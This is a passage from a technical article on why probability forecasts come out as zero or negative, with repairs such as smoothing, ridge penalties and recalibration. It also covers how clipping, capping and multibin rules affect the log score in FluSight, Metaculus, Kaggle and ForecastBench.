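| Boosted trees fitted to squared error | Below 0 or above 1 | Fit to the log score |
| Combining forecasts with negative weights | Below 0 or above 1 | Require non-negative weights that add up to 1 |
| Counting events in a small group | Exactly 0 | Smooth towards the base rate |
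| Isotonic recalibration | Exactly 0 or 1 | Use a smoothed method |
| Logistic regression with separated data | Extremely close to 0 or 1 | Penalize large coefficients |
| Rounding and underflow | Exactly 0 or 1 | Keep more digits, or compute from log-odds |

### Linear probability models

A linear probability model is an ordinary least-squares regression on a 0/1 outcome. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) points out that a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while a linear function of the predictors can fall outside that range.

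Suppose we have 100 cases at each value of x from 0 to 9. The event happens once at x = 7, three times at x = 8, six times at x = 9 and never at lower values, so the base rate is 1%. Least squares gives the forecast

−0.0118 + 0.00485x,

which is negative for the 300 cases with x of 0, 1 or 2. The next table compares this model with some alternatives, all scored on the data used to fit them.

| Model | Forecast at x = 0 | At x = 5 | At x = 9 | Brier score | Log score |
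|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.009900 | 0.0560 |
| Linear | −1.18% | 1.24% | 3.18% | 0.009706 | undefined |
| Linear, negatives set to zero | 0 | 1.24% | 3.18% | 0.009687 | 0.0473 |
| Ramp | 0 | 0 | 5.83% | 0.009542 | 0.0418 |
| Logistic | 0.0003% | 0.08% | 6.64% | 0.009551 | 0.0423 |

Setting the negative forecasts to zero improves the Brier score slightly and makes the log score finite, but a single event at x = 0 would make the log score infinite. The change also raises the average forecast from 1% to 1.21%, so the model predicts about 12 events in data that contain 10.

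The ramp model sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1 during fitting instead of afterwards. In *Another Look at the Linear Probability Model and Nonlinear Index Models*, Chen, Martin and Wooldridge (2023) fit it by least squares because the log-likelihood is undefined outside that range. The ramp model gets the best scores in the table, but it forecasts zero for all 700 cases with x of 6 or less, and an event in any similar case would make its log score infinite.

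Logistic regression instead assumes that the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), are a linear function of x. This logit link keeps every forecast strictly between 0 and 1. If we added a case at x = 0 in which the event happened, the logistic model's average log score would rise from 0.0423 to 0.055, still better than the 0.061 for a constant 1% forecast.

The forecast of 0.0003% at x = 0 depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve, though. Chang (2026), in *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models*, calculates that ruling out a risk of 1% or more with a 5% error rate takes 299 consecutive cases without an event. The 300 cases with x of 0, 1 or 2 are just enough to rule out a risk that high, but far too few to confirm a risk of 0.0003%.

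### Why rare events make negative values more likely

A least-squares line always predicts the base rate at the average x. If the base rate is 1%, the prediction reaches zero after falling only one percentage point.

Whether the fitted line gives negative forecasts depends on how steep it is relative to the base rate, not on the base rate alone. If every risk in the example were a tenth as large, the line would be a tenth as high everywhere, and the same 300 cases would have negative forecasts. The line can be very steep relative to the base rate when the event is rare, because some cases can have many times the average risk. If the average risk is 50%, no case can have more than twice that.

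Having few events also makes the slope less certain. If k predictors are unrelated to a rare event that occurs E times in the data, chance alone gives the fitted values a standard deviation of about √(k/E) times the base rate. With ten predictors and ten events, the standard deviation is about equal to the base rate, so about one in six fitted values would be negative if they were normally distributed. With ten predictors, 1,000 cases and a base rate of 50%, zero would be about ten standard deviations below the average fitted value.

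### The case for linear models

Economists often use linear probability models to estimate a predictor's average partial effect, which is the average change in the probability when that predictor changes. The regression coefficient estimates this effect directly. Chen and colleagues point out that if the predictors are jointly normal, the estimate converges to the true effect as the sample grows, even when many fitted values are below 0 or above 1.

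In one of their simulations, 11.8% of the linear model's fitted values were outside the range from 0 to 1. The model's average estimate of a continuous predictor's average effect was 0.314, close to the true value of 0.312, but it overstated the effect of a yes/no predictor by about 8%. The event happened in 42% of cases, so the simulation is weak evidence about rare events.

Chen and colleagues also say that prediction is not the main use of these models, and a model can estimate the average effect well and still forecast poorly. In the worked example, the coefficient implies that each unit of x adds about half a percentage point of risk, but the observed rate is zero up to x = 6 and rises by three percentage points between x = 8 and x = 9.

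In *In Defense of Logit*, Allison (2017) agrees with three arguments for the linear model made by the policy researcher Paul von Hippel. The linear model is very close to the logistic one for probabilities between 20% and 80%, its results are easier to understand, and it is faster to fit. It may also work outside that range if the probabilities vary little. For rare events, though, the variation must be small in relative terms, because the logistic curve is nearly exponential at low probabilities. A straight line is a poor approximation if the risk varies from 0.1% to 1%, even though that range is less than one percentage point.

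von Hippel doesn't recommend the linear model for this purpose either. He has built models of fraud and loan default, and says that a linear model often assigns poor probabilities to individual transactions or borrowers. He considers logistic regression a more natural choice there.

A linear model can't give negative forecasts if its predictors are yes/no indicators that put every case in exactly one group, because each forecast is then the observed event rate in that group. With a separate indicator for each value of x, the example's forecasts would be 1%, 3% and 6% for the top three groups and exactly zero for the other seven.

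### Boosting and combinations of forecasts

Boosting builds a model by adding up many small ones. *Boosting Algorithms* (2008) describes the version for squared error, which starts from the average outcome, then repeatedly fits a simple model to the remaining errors and adds its predictions to the total. *Boosting for high-dimensional linear models* applies this to 0/1 outcomes and treats the result as an estimated probability. The estimate can be negative even if no group has a negative average outcome.

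For example, suppose there are two yes/no risk factors, A and B, and each combination occurs in a quarter of cases. The event happens in 4% of cases with both factors and never otherwise. The first small tree splits on A and forecasts 2% for cases with it and 0% for cases without. The second splits on B, adding 1 percentage point for cases with it and subtracting 1 for cases without. A case with neither factor therefore gets a forecast of −1%. Adding more single-split trees doesn't change this forecast.

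A negative value is harmless if the goal is only to classify cases as above or below 50%. For probability forecasts, the usual repair is to fit the boosted model to the log score and treat the sum of the trees as the log-odds.

A random forest averages its trees instead of adding them up. *Generalised Boosted Forests* (2021) notes that a forest's predictions are weighted averages of the training outcomes, so they stay within the range of those outcomes. A forest trained on zeros and ones therefore can't give a negative probability, but it can give zero.

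Combining forecasts can also produce a negative probability if some weights are negative. A regression of outcomes on two similar forecasts might give them weights of 1.5 and −0.5. If the forecasts are 0.1% and 0.5%, respectively, the combination is −0.1%. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) avoids this by requiring non-negative weights that sum to 1. The combined forecast then lies between the lowest and highest of the originals, and is zero only if every forecast with a positive weight is zero.

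### Zeros from counting

The simplest estimate of a probability is the number of events, k, divided by the number of similar cases, n. Decision trees compute it from the cases in each final group, or leaf, and nearest-neighbour methods compute it from the most similar past cases. Weather forecasters can compute it from an ensemble, a set of simulations with slightly different starting conditions.

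If the true probability is p, the estimate from n cases is zero with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A leaf with 100 cases and a true risk of 0.5% has a 61% chance of containing no events. Hallerberg and colleagues studied forecasts from a 51-member ensemble. Even if such an ensemble represented the weather perfectly, there would be about a 60% chance that no member would predict an event whose true probability is 1%.

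*Optimal Bayesian design for model discrimination via classification* (2018) says that a single classification tree will almost certainly give zero probability to the true outcome of at least one case in an independent test sample, and that a random forest is also very likely to do so. The paper therefore estimates the log score on the training data. For a single tree, at least, this hides the problem, because the leaf containing a training case always includes that case's own outcome and so never gives it zero probability.

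A forest that counts votes also has limited precision. With 500 trees, it can't give any probability between 0 and 0.2%. *To tune or not to tune the number of trees* (2017) adds a tiny constant to keep the log score finite, and notes that the mlr software package similarly adds 10⁻¹⁵ when the probability is zero. If the event then happens, mlr's constant alone sets the penalty at 34.5.

### Isotonic recalibration

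Recalibration uses a separate set of cases, the calibration set, to convert a model's raw scores into better probabilities. One method, isotonic regression, fits a step function that never falls as the raw score rises. If the lowest-scoring cases in the calibration set include no events, they all get a probability of exactly zero.

Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) explain in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees* that, unless the event is truly impossible at the low model scores that receive a forecast of zero, it will almost certainly happen in one of those cases if the test is large enough. They compared several recalibration methods on Adult, a standard machine-learning dataset, using 1,000 calibration cases and nearly 44,000 test cases. After isotonic recalibration, all six models had an infinite log score.

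Someone comparing only Brier scores would usually have preferred the method that gave infinite log scores. Its Brier scores ranged from 0.104 to 0.114, and for five of the six models they were better than those of Platt's method, which fits a logistic curve to the raw scores.

Platt's method stays finite because it fits the curve to values strictly between 0 and 1. With k₊ events and k₋ non-events in the calibration set, it replaces outcomes of 1 with (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) and outcomes of 0 with 1/(k₋ + 2). If there are 10 events in 1,000 cases, no forecast can be lower than about 0.1%. The average forecast rises only from 1% to about 1.02%, because the small increase for non-events nearly cancels the reduction for events.

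Vovk and colleagues propose another method, called Venn-Abers prediction. For each new case, it fits the isotonic curve twice, once as if the event had happened and once as if it hadn't. This gives two probabilities, p₁ and p₀, which it combines into

p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁).

If p₀ is zero, p₁ is still positive, so the result can't be zero. On the Adult data, the method had a finite log score and a better Brier score than isotonic regression for all six models. A version that averages over several splits of the training data did better still, with log scores from 0.319 to 0.354, compared with 0.343 to 0.384 for Platt's method. A reviewer suggested the simpler repair of adding two artificial calibration cases, an event with the lowest possible score and a non-event with the highest.

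### Smoothing and mixing

Smoothing adds pseudo-counts to the observed cases. The best-known version, often called the Laplace correction, replaces k/n with

(k + 1)/(n + 2),

as if we had seen one more event and one more non-event. Hallerberg and colleagues did this by adding two imaginary ensemble members, and acknowledged that it introduced some bias. With 51 real members, their lowest possible forecast was 1/53, or about 1.9%, which is 19 times too high for an event with a probability of 0.1%.

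The bias is worst when the true rate is far below 1/n. For example, the Laplace correction gives 0.98% for a leaf with 100 cases and no events. If the true risk is 0.001%, that estimate is about 980 times too high and adds 0.0098 to the expected log score, which would be 0.000125 with the true probability.

These errors add up over many leaves. Suppose a tree divides 10,000 cases into 100 equal leaves, and the data contain 10 events. The observed frequencies correctly imply a total of 10 events, but the smoothed ones imply about 108, regardless of which leaves contain the events.

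A better method for rare events is to smooth towards the base rate, b, instead of towards one half:

(k + mb)/(n + m).

Here m is the number of pseudo-cases. If b is 0.1% and m is 100, a leaf with 100 cases and no events gets a forecast of 0.05%, and the forecasts for all 100 leaves still add up to 10 events. If the true risk is 0.001%, this forecast adds about 0.00045 to the expected log score, less than a twentieth of what the Laplace correction adds. Both formulas are special cases of the beta-prior estimate that Chang describes, (k + a)/(n + a + b′), where a and b′ are the pseudo-counts of events and non-events. Held-out data can help in choosing m.

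Smoothing can improve the log score while worsening the Brier score. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) tested the Laplace correction on 30 real datasets and found that it generally improved the log score. The results also agreed with Boström's 2007 finding that the correction worsened accuracy and the Brier score. The break-even rate for constant forecasts helps explain the difference between the two scores. In a leaf with no observed events, replacing zero with 1/(n + 2) improves the expected Brier score only if the true risk is above half that value, or about 0.49% for a leaf with 100 cases. The expected log score improves for any positive risk.

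Mixing works on forecasts from any source, as long as they are already between 0 and 1. It replaces q with

(1 − w)q + wb,

where w is a small weight on the base rate. If w is 1% and b is 0.1%, the lowest possible forecast is 0.001%, so the largest penalty for an event is 11.5. The cost is small. When the event happens, mixing can add at most −ln(0.99), or about 0.01, to the log score, and when it doesn't, mixing can add at most about 0.00001. If the event happens in 0.1% of cases, the average log score can therefore get worse by at most about 0.00002.

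Mixing is a poor repair for negative forecasts, however. In the linear example, raising the lowest forecast to zero would require a weight of 54% on the base rate, which would shrink the differences between forecasts by more than half.

### Separation in logistic regression

As Chang notes, logistic regression can't give a probability of exactly 0 or 1 if its coefficients are finite. But the best-fitting coefficients may not be finite. Suppose we replace x in the worked example with a yes/no predictor for whether x is at least 7. None of the 700 cases below 7 has an event, so lowering their forecast always improves the fit. The coefficient grows without limit, and the forecast for these cases depends on when the software stops.

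Statisticians call this separation. According to *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (2018), Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that at least one maximum likelihood coefficient is infinite if and only if the data are separated. Separation is common with rare events because a few events are easy to separate from the non-events, especially with many predictors.

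A penalty on large coefficients keeps them finite. Ridge regression, for example, subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared coefficients from the log-likelihood. Chang compared this method with ordinary logistic regression in simulations. The table shows median log scores on test data when the base rate was 1%.

| Predictors | Training cases | Average number of events | Ordinary | Ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
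| 3 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.076 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 500 | 5.0 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 19.7 | 0.048 | 0.048 |
| 20 | 500 | 5.0 | 0.389 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.067 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 10.1 | 0.557 | 0.063 |

Ridge regression prevented the very bad scores, but it didn't make up for the lack of events. Always forecasting 1% would get an expected log score of about 0.056, as good as ridge regression with 20 predictors and better than with 50.

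Chang also predicted poor health in data from the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, where 1.5% of observations were of people in poor health. With 27 terms based on six predictors and only 200 training cases, about three of them events, a nearly unpenalized model was unstable in every run. Its average log score was 0.002, compared with 0.033 for ridge regression. Scores this low almost certainly come from the training data, where a model that separates events from non-events looks nearly perfect.

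### Firth's method and its effect on forecasts

Another popular repair for separation is Firth's method, which penalizes the likelihood with the Jeffreys prior. It reduces bias in the coefficients, but *Firth's logistic regression with rare events* (Puhr, Heinze and colleagues, 2021) shows that it pushes forecasts towards one half.

In their simplest example, the event occurs in 5 of 100 people without a risk factor and 1 of 5 people with the risk factor. Ordinary logistic regression gives the observed rates, 5% and 20%. Firth's method is equivalent here to adding half an observation to each cell of the two-by-two table, which raises the forecasts to 5.44% and 25%. The average forecast is then 11.6% higher, in relative terms, than the observed event rate.

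Puhr and colleagues give a rough formula for the average forecast with k events, N cases and p predictors:

(k + (p + 1)/2)/(N + p + 1).

With ten predictors, this gives 1.18% instead of 1% for 30 events in 3,000 cases, and 1.53% instead of 1% for 10 events in 1,000 cases. The bias is therefore largest when events are scarce, which is when people are most likely to use the method.

Firth's method has two proposed corrections, FLIC and FLAC. FLIC re-estimates the intercept so that the average forecast matches the observed frequency, and keeps the other coefficients unchanged. FLAC treats Firth's method as adding artificial cases to the data, and includes an extra predictor that distinguishes them from the real ones.

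They tested these and other methods in 45 simulated settings with ten predictors and base rates from 1% to 10%. The table shows the typical (root mean squared) error of the forecasts, in percentage points, for 3,000 cases and a base rate of 1%.

| Method | Moderate effects | Strong effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| Firth | 0.97 | 1.44 |
| FLIC | 0.82 | 1.30 |
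| FLAC | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| Ridge | 0.60 | 1.25 |

Ridge regression had the smallest errors in 44 of the 45 settings, although its advantage nearly disappeared when the effects were strong. Puhr and colleagues recommend it if the only aim is to minimize these errors, and FLAC or another mild penalty if users also need valid confidence intervals for the effects.

These results don't settle which method is best under the log score, because squared errors give little weight to relative errors in small probabilities. Puhr and colleagues also found that ridge regression strongly overestimated low risks in a setting with a 2% base rate. They excluded the few datasets with separation, so their simulations don't show how well each method handles it.

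One of the competing methods, proposed by Gary King and Langche Zeng, produced negative probabilities. It corrects a Firth forecast q by subtracting h(0.5 − q), where h measures how unusual the case's predictors are. This makes the average forecast correct, but for a small q the result is negative if h is more than about 2q. For example, if q is 1% and h is 0.03, the corrected forecast is −0.47%. In 17 of the 45 settings, the method gave some forecasts outside the range from 0 to 1, as low as −0.02.

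### Rounding and underflow

A valid forecast can become zero when someone stores or displays it. If a website accepts only whole percentages, a forecast of 0.4% becomes 0. Keeping more digits prevents this.

Underflow happens when a number is too small for the computer to represent. In standard double-precision arithmetic, multiplying 200 probabilities of 1% should give 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ but gives zero. A logistic model's forecast becomes exactly 0 when its log-odds are below about −745. It becomes exactly 1 at log-odds of only about 37, because the numbers a computer can represent are spaced more widely near 1 than near 0. In Chang's RAND example with 500 training cases, the largest log-odds in a typical run had an absolute value of about 430.

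Computing the log score directly from the log-odds avoids this. If η is the log-odds, let z be −η if the event happens and η if it doesn't. The log score is ln(1 + eᶻ), which is safer to compute as

max(z, 0) + ln(1 + e^(−|z|)),

because eᶻ can itself be too large to represent. An event with log-odds of −800 then gets a penalty of 800 instead of infinity. This fixes only the arithmetic, so if the extreme log-odds came from separation, the model still needs a penalty.

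## What do clipping and capping do to the log score?

Tournament organisers and software developers often have to score other people's forecasts of zero and can't repair the models behind them, so many change the log score to keep every penalty finite. Clipping moves each forecast to the nearest value between ε and 1 − ε before scoring it, where ε is a small number such as 0.0001. Capping leaves the forecast unchanged and limits the penalty to a maximum, L.

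Clipping and capping give almost identical penalties, but the small difference between them determines whether honest forecasting is still the best strategy. Suppose ε is e⁻¹⁰, or about 0.0045%, and L is 10. If the event happens after a forecast of zero, both methods give a penalty of 10. If it doesn't happen, capping gives a penalty of 0, while clipping gives −ln(1 − ε), or about 0.000045.

### Clipping keeps the score proper

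Under the ordinary log score, the expected loss falls until the forecast q reaches the forecaster's belief p, then rises. Clipping leaves this curve unchanged between ε and 1 − ε and makes it flat outside those limits. If p is between the limits, the lowest point is still at q = p. If p is below ε, the curve is flat from 0 to ε and then rises, so every forecast from 0 to ε, including p, minimizes the expected loss. Likewise, if p is above 1 − ε, every forecast from 1 − ε to 1 minimizes it.

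The clipped score is proper because no report has a better expected score than an honest one. It isn't strictly proper, because someone who believes the risk is below ε can report any number from 0 to ε and expect the same score. If ε is 0.1%, a careful forecast of 0.05% gets the same score as a careless forecast of zero.

Apart from a constant, the clipped log score is the same as the restricted log score that Flores and colleagues used for a limited range of thresholds. It leaves out users who would act at a risk below ε, which is a serious omission if the forecasts are meant for them.

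### Capping makes the score improper

Suppose someone believes that the event has a small probability p. Under a cap of L, reporting zero has an expected loss of pL. If p is at least e^(−L), the cap doesn't affect an honest report, which has an expected loss of

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) ≈ p(1 − ln p).

Zero does better if L is less than 1 − ln p, which means that p is below about

e^(1 − L).

Reporting zero also does better than an honest report when p is below e^(−L). Both get a penalty of L if the event happens, but the honest report gets a slightly higher penalty if it doesn't.

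If the loss is capped at L = 10, a forecaster who believes the risk is below about 0.012% gets a lower expected loss by reporting zero. For a belief of 0.005%, the expected loss is 0.000545 for an honest report and 0.0005 for a report of zero. Dishonest reporting lowers the expected loss by at most about e^(−L) per case, or 0.000045 when L is 10.

A lower cap makes zero the best report for a wider range of beliefs. With L = 5, that range is everything below about 1.8%. If the true probability is 0.1%, reporting it gives an expected loss of about 0.0060 per case, compared with 0.005 for reporting zero. Clipping at ε = e^(−L) gives the same penalty for a missed event without rewarding false reports of zero, so an organiser who wants a maximum penalty has no reason to prefer capping.

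### The choice of ε can decide the result

The clipped log score is proper for any ε below one half, so properness doesn't help in choosing ε. The next table shows how much the choice matters when the true probability is 0.1%.

| Clipping limit ε | Where it comes from | Penalty for an event after a forecast of 0 | Expected score of always forecasting 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | scikit-learn, 64-bit numbers | 36.0 | 0.0360 |
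| 10⁻¹⁵ | scikit-learn's old default | 34.5 | 0.0345 |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | scikit-learn, 32-bit numbers | 15.9 | 0.0159 |
| e⁻¹⁰ | matches a cap of 10 | 10 | 0.0100 |
| 0.098% | scikit-learn, 16-bit numbers | 6.9 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1% | Metaculus's lowest forecast | 6.9 | 0.0079 |

A constant forecast of 0.1%, the base rate, has an expected score of 0.0079 in every row. With the old scikit-learn default, a constant forecast of zero scores more than four times as badly as the base rate. With ε at 0.1%, the two forecasts tie because clipping raises the zero to 0.1%.

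The choice of ε can also reverse a ranking. A constant forecast of 1% has an expected score of 0.0146. It beats a forecast of zero if ε is below about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and loses to it if ε is between that value and 1%. Both forecasts are wrong, and we can't determine from the data which ε ranks them correctly.

A single missed event can matter just as much in a real sample. Changing ε from 10⁻¹⁵ to 0.1% cuts the penalty for one miss by 27.6, which changes the average score over 10,000 cases by 0.0028, about a third of the base-rate forecast's expected score. It is therefore worth choosing ε before looking at the results, reporting how many forecasts it changed, and repeating the comparison with another value of ε.

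### What scikit-learn does

According to an earlier documentation page, the default clipping limit in scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.log_loss* was 10⁻¹⁵ until version 1.2 replaced it with the machine precision of the forecasts' data type, which is the gap between 1 and the next larger number that the type can represent. From version 1.3, the developers discouraged users from setting their own limit, and they removed the option for version 1.5. The current documentation still gives machine precision as the limit.

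Converting forecasts from 64-bit to 16-bit numbers to save memory therefore reduces the penalty for a missed event from 36.0 to 6.9, and the user may not notice. Users can still choose a larger ε by clipping the forecasts before they call the function. Anyone who wants the true infinite penalty has to write their own code.

### The CDC's flu forecasting challenge

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has run a flu forecasting challenge, FluSight, since the 2013–14 season. For most of its history, teams divided their probability among many bins, such as the weeks in which the flu season might start. Each team's score was the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct bin, or to a small group of bins around it.

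The CDC's published rules give a score of −10, or a penalty of 10 when written as a loss, to "undefined natural logs", which occur when a team gives the outcome a probability of zero. Read literally, the rule replaces only the infinite penalties, so a forecast of one in a million would get a penalty of 13.8 if the outcome occurred, worse than the 10 for a forecast of zero. *Dynamic Bayesian Influenza Forecasting in the United States with Hierarchical Discrepancy* (2017) restates the rule in the same way.

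Later analyses capped every penalty at 10. The scoring function *score_entry* (2020), from a software package for the challenge, changes any score below −10 to −10. *Aggregating forecasts of multiple respiratory pathogens supports more accurate forecasting* uses the same floor, and *Fast and accurate influenza forecasting in the United States with Inferno* writes the score as the larger of −10 and ln p. With this cap, a forecast of zero no longer gets a smaller penalty than a forecast of one in a million when the outcome occurs. But the score is still improper, as Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*.

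Teams could gain little by exploiting the cap. Suppose a team believes that each of 100 unlikely bins has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, for a total of 0.45%. If the score counts a single bin, giving them all zero and scaling up the other probabilities improves the team's expected score by only about 0.0045.

The CDC's rules also gave −10 to missing forecasts and to those whose probabilities added up to more than 1.1. Unless the organisers rescaled the forecasts, a team could therefore have raised every probability by 10% and improved its score by ln 1.1, or 0.095, on each forecast.

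### Bracher's proof about the multibin score

Until the 2018–19 season, the challenge also gave teams credit for near misses. Its multibin score added the probabilities of the correct bin and nearby bins before taking the logarithm. It included bins within one week on each side for the timing of the season, and five bins on each side for flu levels, where each bin was 0.1 percentage points wide.

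Bracher (2019) proved in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score* that this score is improper. Suppose a forecast is blurred by replacing each bin's probability with the average over that bin and its d neighbours on each side. The multibin score equals the logarithm of the blurred forecast's probability for the correct bin, plus the constant ln(2d + 1). Because the ordinary log score is proper, a team expects the best score when its blurred forecast matches its belief. It therefore has an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than its belief.

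In one of Bracher's examples, a forecaster believes that flu has a 1/3 chance of peaking in week 4, a 1/4 chance each for weeks 3 and 5, and a 1/12 chance each for weeks 2 and 6. The forecaster minimizes expected loss by reporting 1/2 for week 4, 1/4 each for weeks 3 and 5, and zero for weeks 2 and 6. The expected loss is then 0.375, compared with 0.447 for the honest report. The rule thus rewards the forecaster for giving zero probability to two weeks that they believe have a combined chance of 1/6.

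Bracher then applied the strategy to real forecasts by a team from Los Alamos National Laboratory for the 2016–17 season. The average score improved for all seven forecasting targets, by between 0.03 and 0.11. For flu levels one week ahead, the average loss fell from 0.30 to 0.19. The altered forecasts for these levels put probability in spikes with gaps between them, which would be of little use to a health official. These results cover one team's national forecasts in one season, but the proof applies generally.

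Bracher strongly doubted that any team had deliberately exploited the score. But a team could exploit it unintentionally by tuning its model to get the best multibin score on past data.

The challenge switched to scoring a single bin in 2019–20 but kept the cap of 10. *Accurate influenza forecasts using type-specific incidence data for small geographic units* attributes the switch to Bracher's work and the published response to it.

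More recently, the challenge has asked for interval forecasts of hospital admissions. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* scored these mainly with the weighted interval score, which compares a set of prediction intervals with the observed value. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* (Hines, Mathis and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a form of the log score for the older seasons and a form of the weighted interval score for the newer ones.

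The weighted interval score approximates another proper score, the continuous ranked probability score, which equals the Brier score for a yes/no event. The weighted interval score needs no arbitrary limit, which Bracher and colleagues consider a practical advantage. They also say it may be too lenient in some settings, and the log score may be more appropriate if a single misguided forecast would have severe consequences.

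### Metaculus limits the forecasts themselves

Metaculus accepts only forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9% on yes/no questions. This has the same effect as clipping, except that forecasters can see the limit when they forecast. Someone who believes the risk is 0.01% does best to report 0.1%. This raises their expected log score by about 0.0007 per question, a small penalty, but the site can't reward them for knowing that the risk is ten times lower than the limit.

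The limits also determine the worst possible Baseline score, which Metaculus scales so that a forecast of 50% gets 0 points and a perfect forecast gets 100. For a probability q given to what happened, the score is

100(1 + ln q/ln 2).

At q = 0.1%, this is −897. The best possible score, at 99.9%, is +99.9.

For questions about a continuous quantity, Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast to prevent extreme scores. This resembles mixing with the base rate, which is a safe fix when forecasters do it themselves. But if an organiser mixes yes/no forecasts after people submit them, the log score becomes improper for the same reason as the multibin score. Suppose the organiser replaces each forecast q with 0.99q + 0.005, which gives a coin flip 1% of the weight. Someone who believes the risk is 1% then gets the best expected score by reporting about 0.5%, which the organiser's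 formula turns into 1%. Anyone who believes the risk is 0.5% or less does best by reporting zero. Clipping at 0.5% would give the same maximum penalty and keep honest reporting among the best choices.

### Using the Brier score to avoid the adjustment

Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, studied whether the language people use to explain their forecasts reveals how skilled they are. They collected 426,909 predictions on 441 yes/no questions from the website Good Judgment Open. Forecasts of 0% and 100% were "not uncommon", so the log score would have needed adjusting. They chose the Brier score because there were many possible adjustments and they found it hard to justify one over another.

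The Brier score doesn't require choosing ε, but it barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If those differences matter, it may be better to use the log score with several values of ε and see whether the ranking changes.

### Kaggle's basketball contest

The data science website Kaggle runs an annual contest to forecast the US college basketball tournaments. Google's *One Shining AI Moment* announced that the 2018 contest would use log loss. Jim Pleuss and Dusty Turner, who have entered since 2021, report in *Model Deep Dive* that Kaggle switched to the Brier score in 2023. The 2026 contest also used the Brier score and accepted forecasts as extreme as 0.000001, according to qrytics' *Kaggle Submission Guide*.

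In 2018, the statistician Lopez argued that Kaggle should stop using log loss because the contest rewarded luck. He and a partner had won the first contest in 2014, but he estimated that even if their model had given the true probability for every game, they would probably have finished outside the top ten.

The small number of games was a problem because changing one forecast could affect a contestant's score by about as much as the gap between gold and bronze. In 2018, Virginia lost to UMBC, a heavy underdog. A contestant who had given Virginia a 99% chance instead of 95% received an extra penalty of 1.6, or 0.026 per game over the tournament's 63 games. *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) lists the scores needed for medals in the 2022 men's contest as 0.585 for gold and 0.611 for bronze, a gap of 0.027.

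Pleuss and Turner's results fit this argument. They came second out of 707 entries in 2021, then 430th out of 930 in 2022 with almost the same model. But skill still matters. The *Forecast Sports Outcomes under Efficient Market Hypothesis* team finished in the top 10% in five of nine contests from 2019 to 2025. None of those five was a men's-only contest, and the medal scores suggest that men's games are harder to predict.

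Lopez also objected that the prizes encouraged gambling, because only the top few contestants won money and finishing last was no worse than finishing in the middle. He estimated that assigning a 100% probability to a single first-round upset would have raised his chance of winning in 2014 from about 1 in 40 to about 1 in 15. One team that gambled on upsets came third in 2016 and was in or heading for the bottom 15 in each of the next two years.

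Contestants could also submit two entries. In the first, Lopez and his partner gave one side of the draw a probability of 1 of winning the final, and in the second they did the same for the other side, so one entry was sure to be right about the final. Lopez estimated that this roughly doubled their chance of winning the contest.

An infinite penalty doesn't deter this kind of gambling, because a contestant who can no longer win the prize has nothing to lose. MacKay saw this in his department's football tournament, which changed from the Brier score to the log score after 2014. Towards the end, some players put 100% on one result and finished with a score of minus infinity.

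The Brier score reduces the reward for a successful gamble but doesn't remove it. If a team with a 5% chance wins, a contestant who gave it 100% instead of 5% gains 3.0 under the log score and 0.90 under the Brier score. The log score penalizes small errors near 50% about twice as much as the Brier score does, so relative to those penalties, the gamble's gain is about 1.7 times as large under the log score. RPubs' *The Competition*, a set of course notes on the 2023 contest, still shows students how to gamble by giving Kansas a 100% chance of winning every game.

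The Brier score doesn't solve the problem of having too few games either. By MacKay's formula, someone whose forecasts are off by 10 percentage points in evenly matched games has about a one in five chance of getting a better Brier score over 63 games than someone who knows the true probabilities. Lopez preferred a different solution, which was to have contestants forecast the points margin and their uncertainty about it. This would use more information from each game.

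### ForecastBench and the Brier Index

ForecastBench tests how well AI systems forecast real events. According to Epoch AI, its questions come from prediction markets and from databases of events and economic statistics. Its main measure is the Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100%.

A perfect forecaster gets 100%, and one who always says 50% gets 50%. The formula uses a Brier score averaged over many questions and adjusted for their difficulty. This score is always finite, so forecasts of zero need no clipping.

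Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that the index was strictly proper because it ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score. They withdrew the claim in a March 2026 addendum. For a single question, the square root turns the Brier score into the absolute error, which isn't a proper score.

Averaging over many questions before taking the square root reduces the problem, but rare events require a very large number of questions. Suppose someone gives the same forecast on 1,000 independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that none of the events happens. If none does, the square root of the average Brier score equals the forecast. As a result, a forecast of zero has a slightly better expected index than a forecast of the true probability. The distortion should be much smaller on ForecastBench as a whole, because its average Brier score depends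 mainly on less extreme questions and varies too little for the square root to matter much.

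## How does the choice of score change cross-validation?

Cross-validation compares models on cases that played no part in fitting them. The usual procedure is:

1. Divide the cases into groups called folds, often ten.
2. Set one fold aside, fit every candidate model to the other nine, and forecast the cases in the fold set aside.
3. Do the same for each of the other folds, so that every case gets one forecast from each candidate.
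4. Average each candidate's scores over all cases and select the candidate with the lowest average.
5. Fit the selected candidate again, using all the data.

The candidates can be different kinds of model or one model with different settings, such as penalty strength. In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single case.

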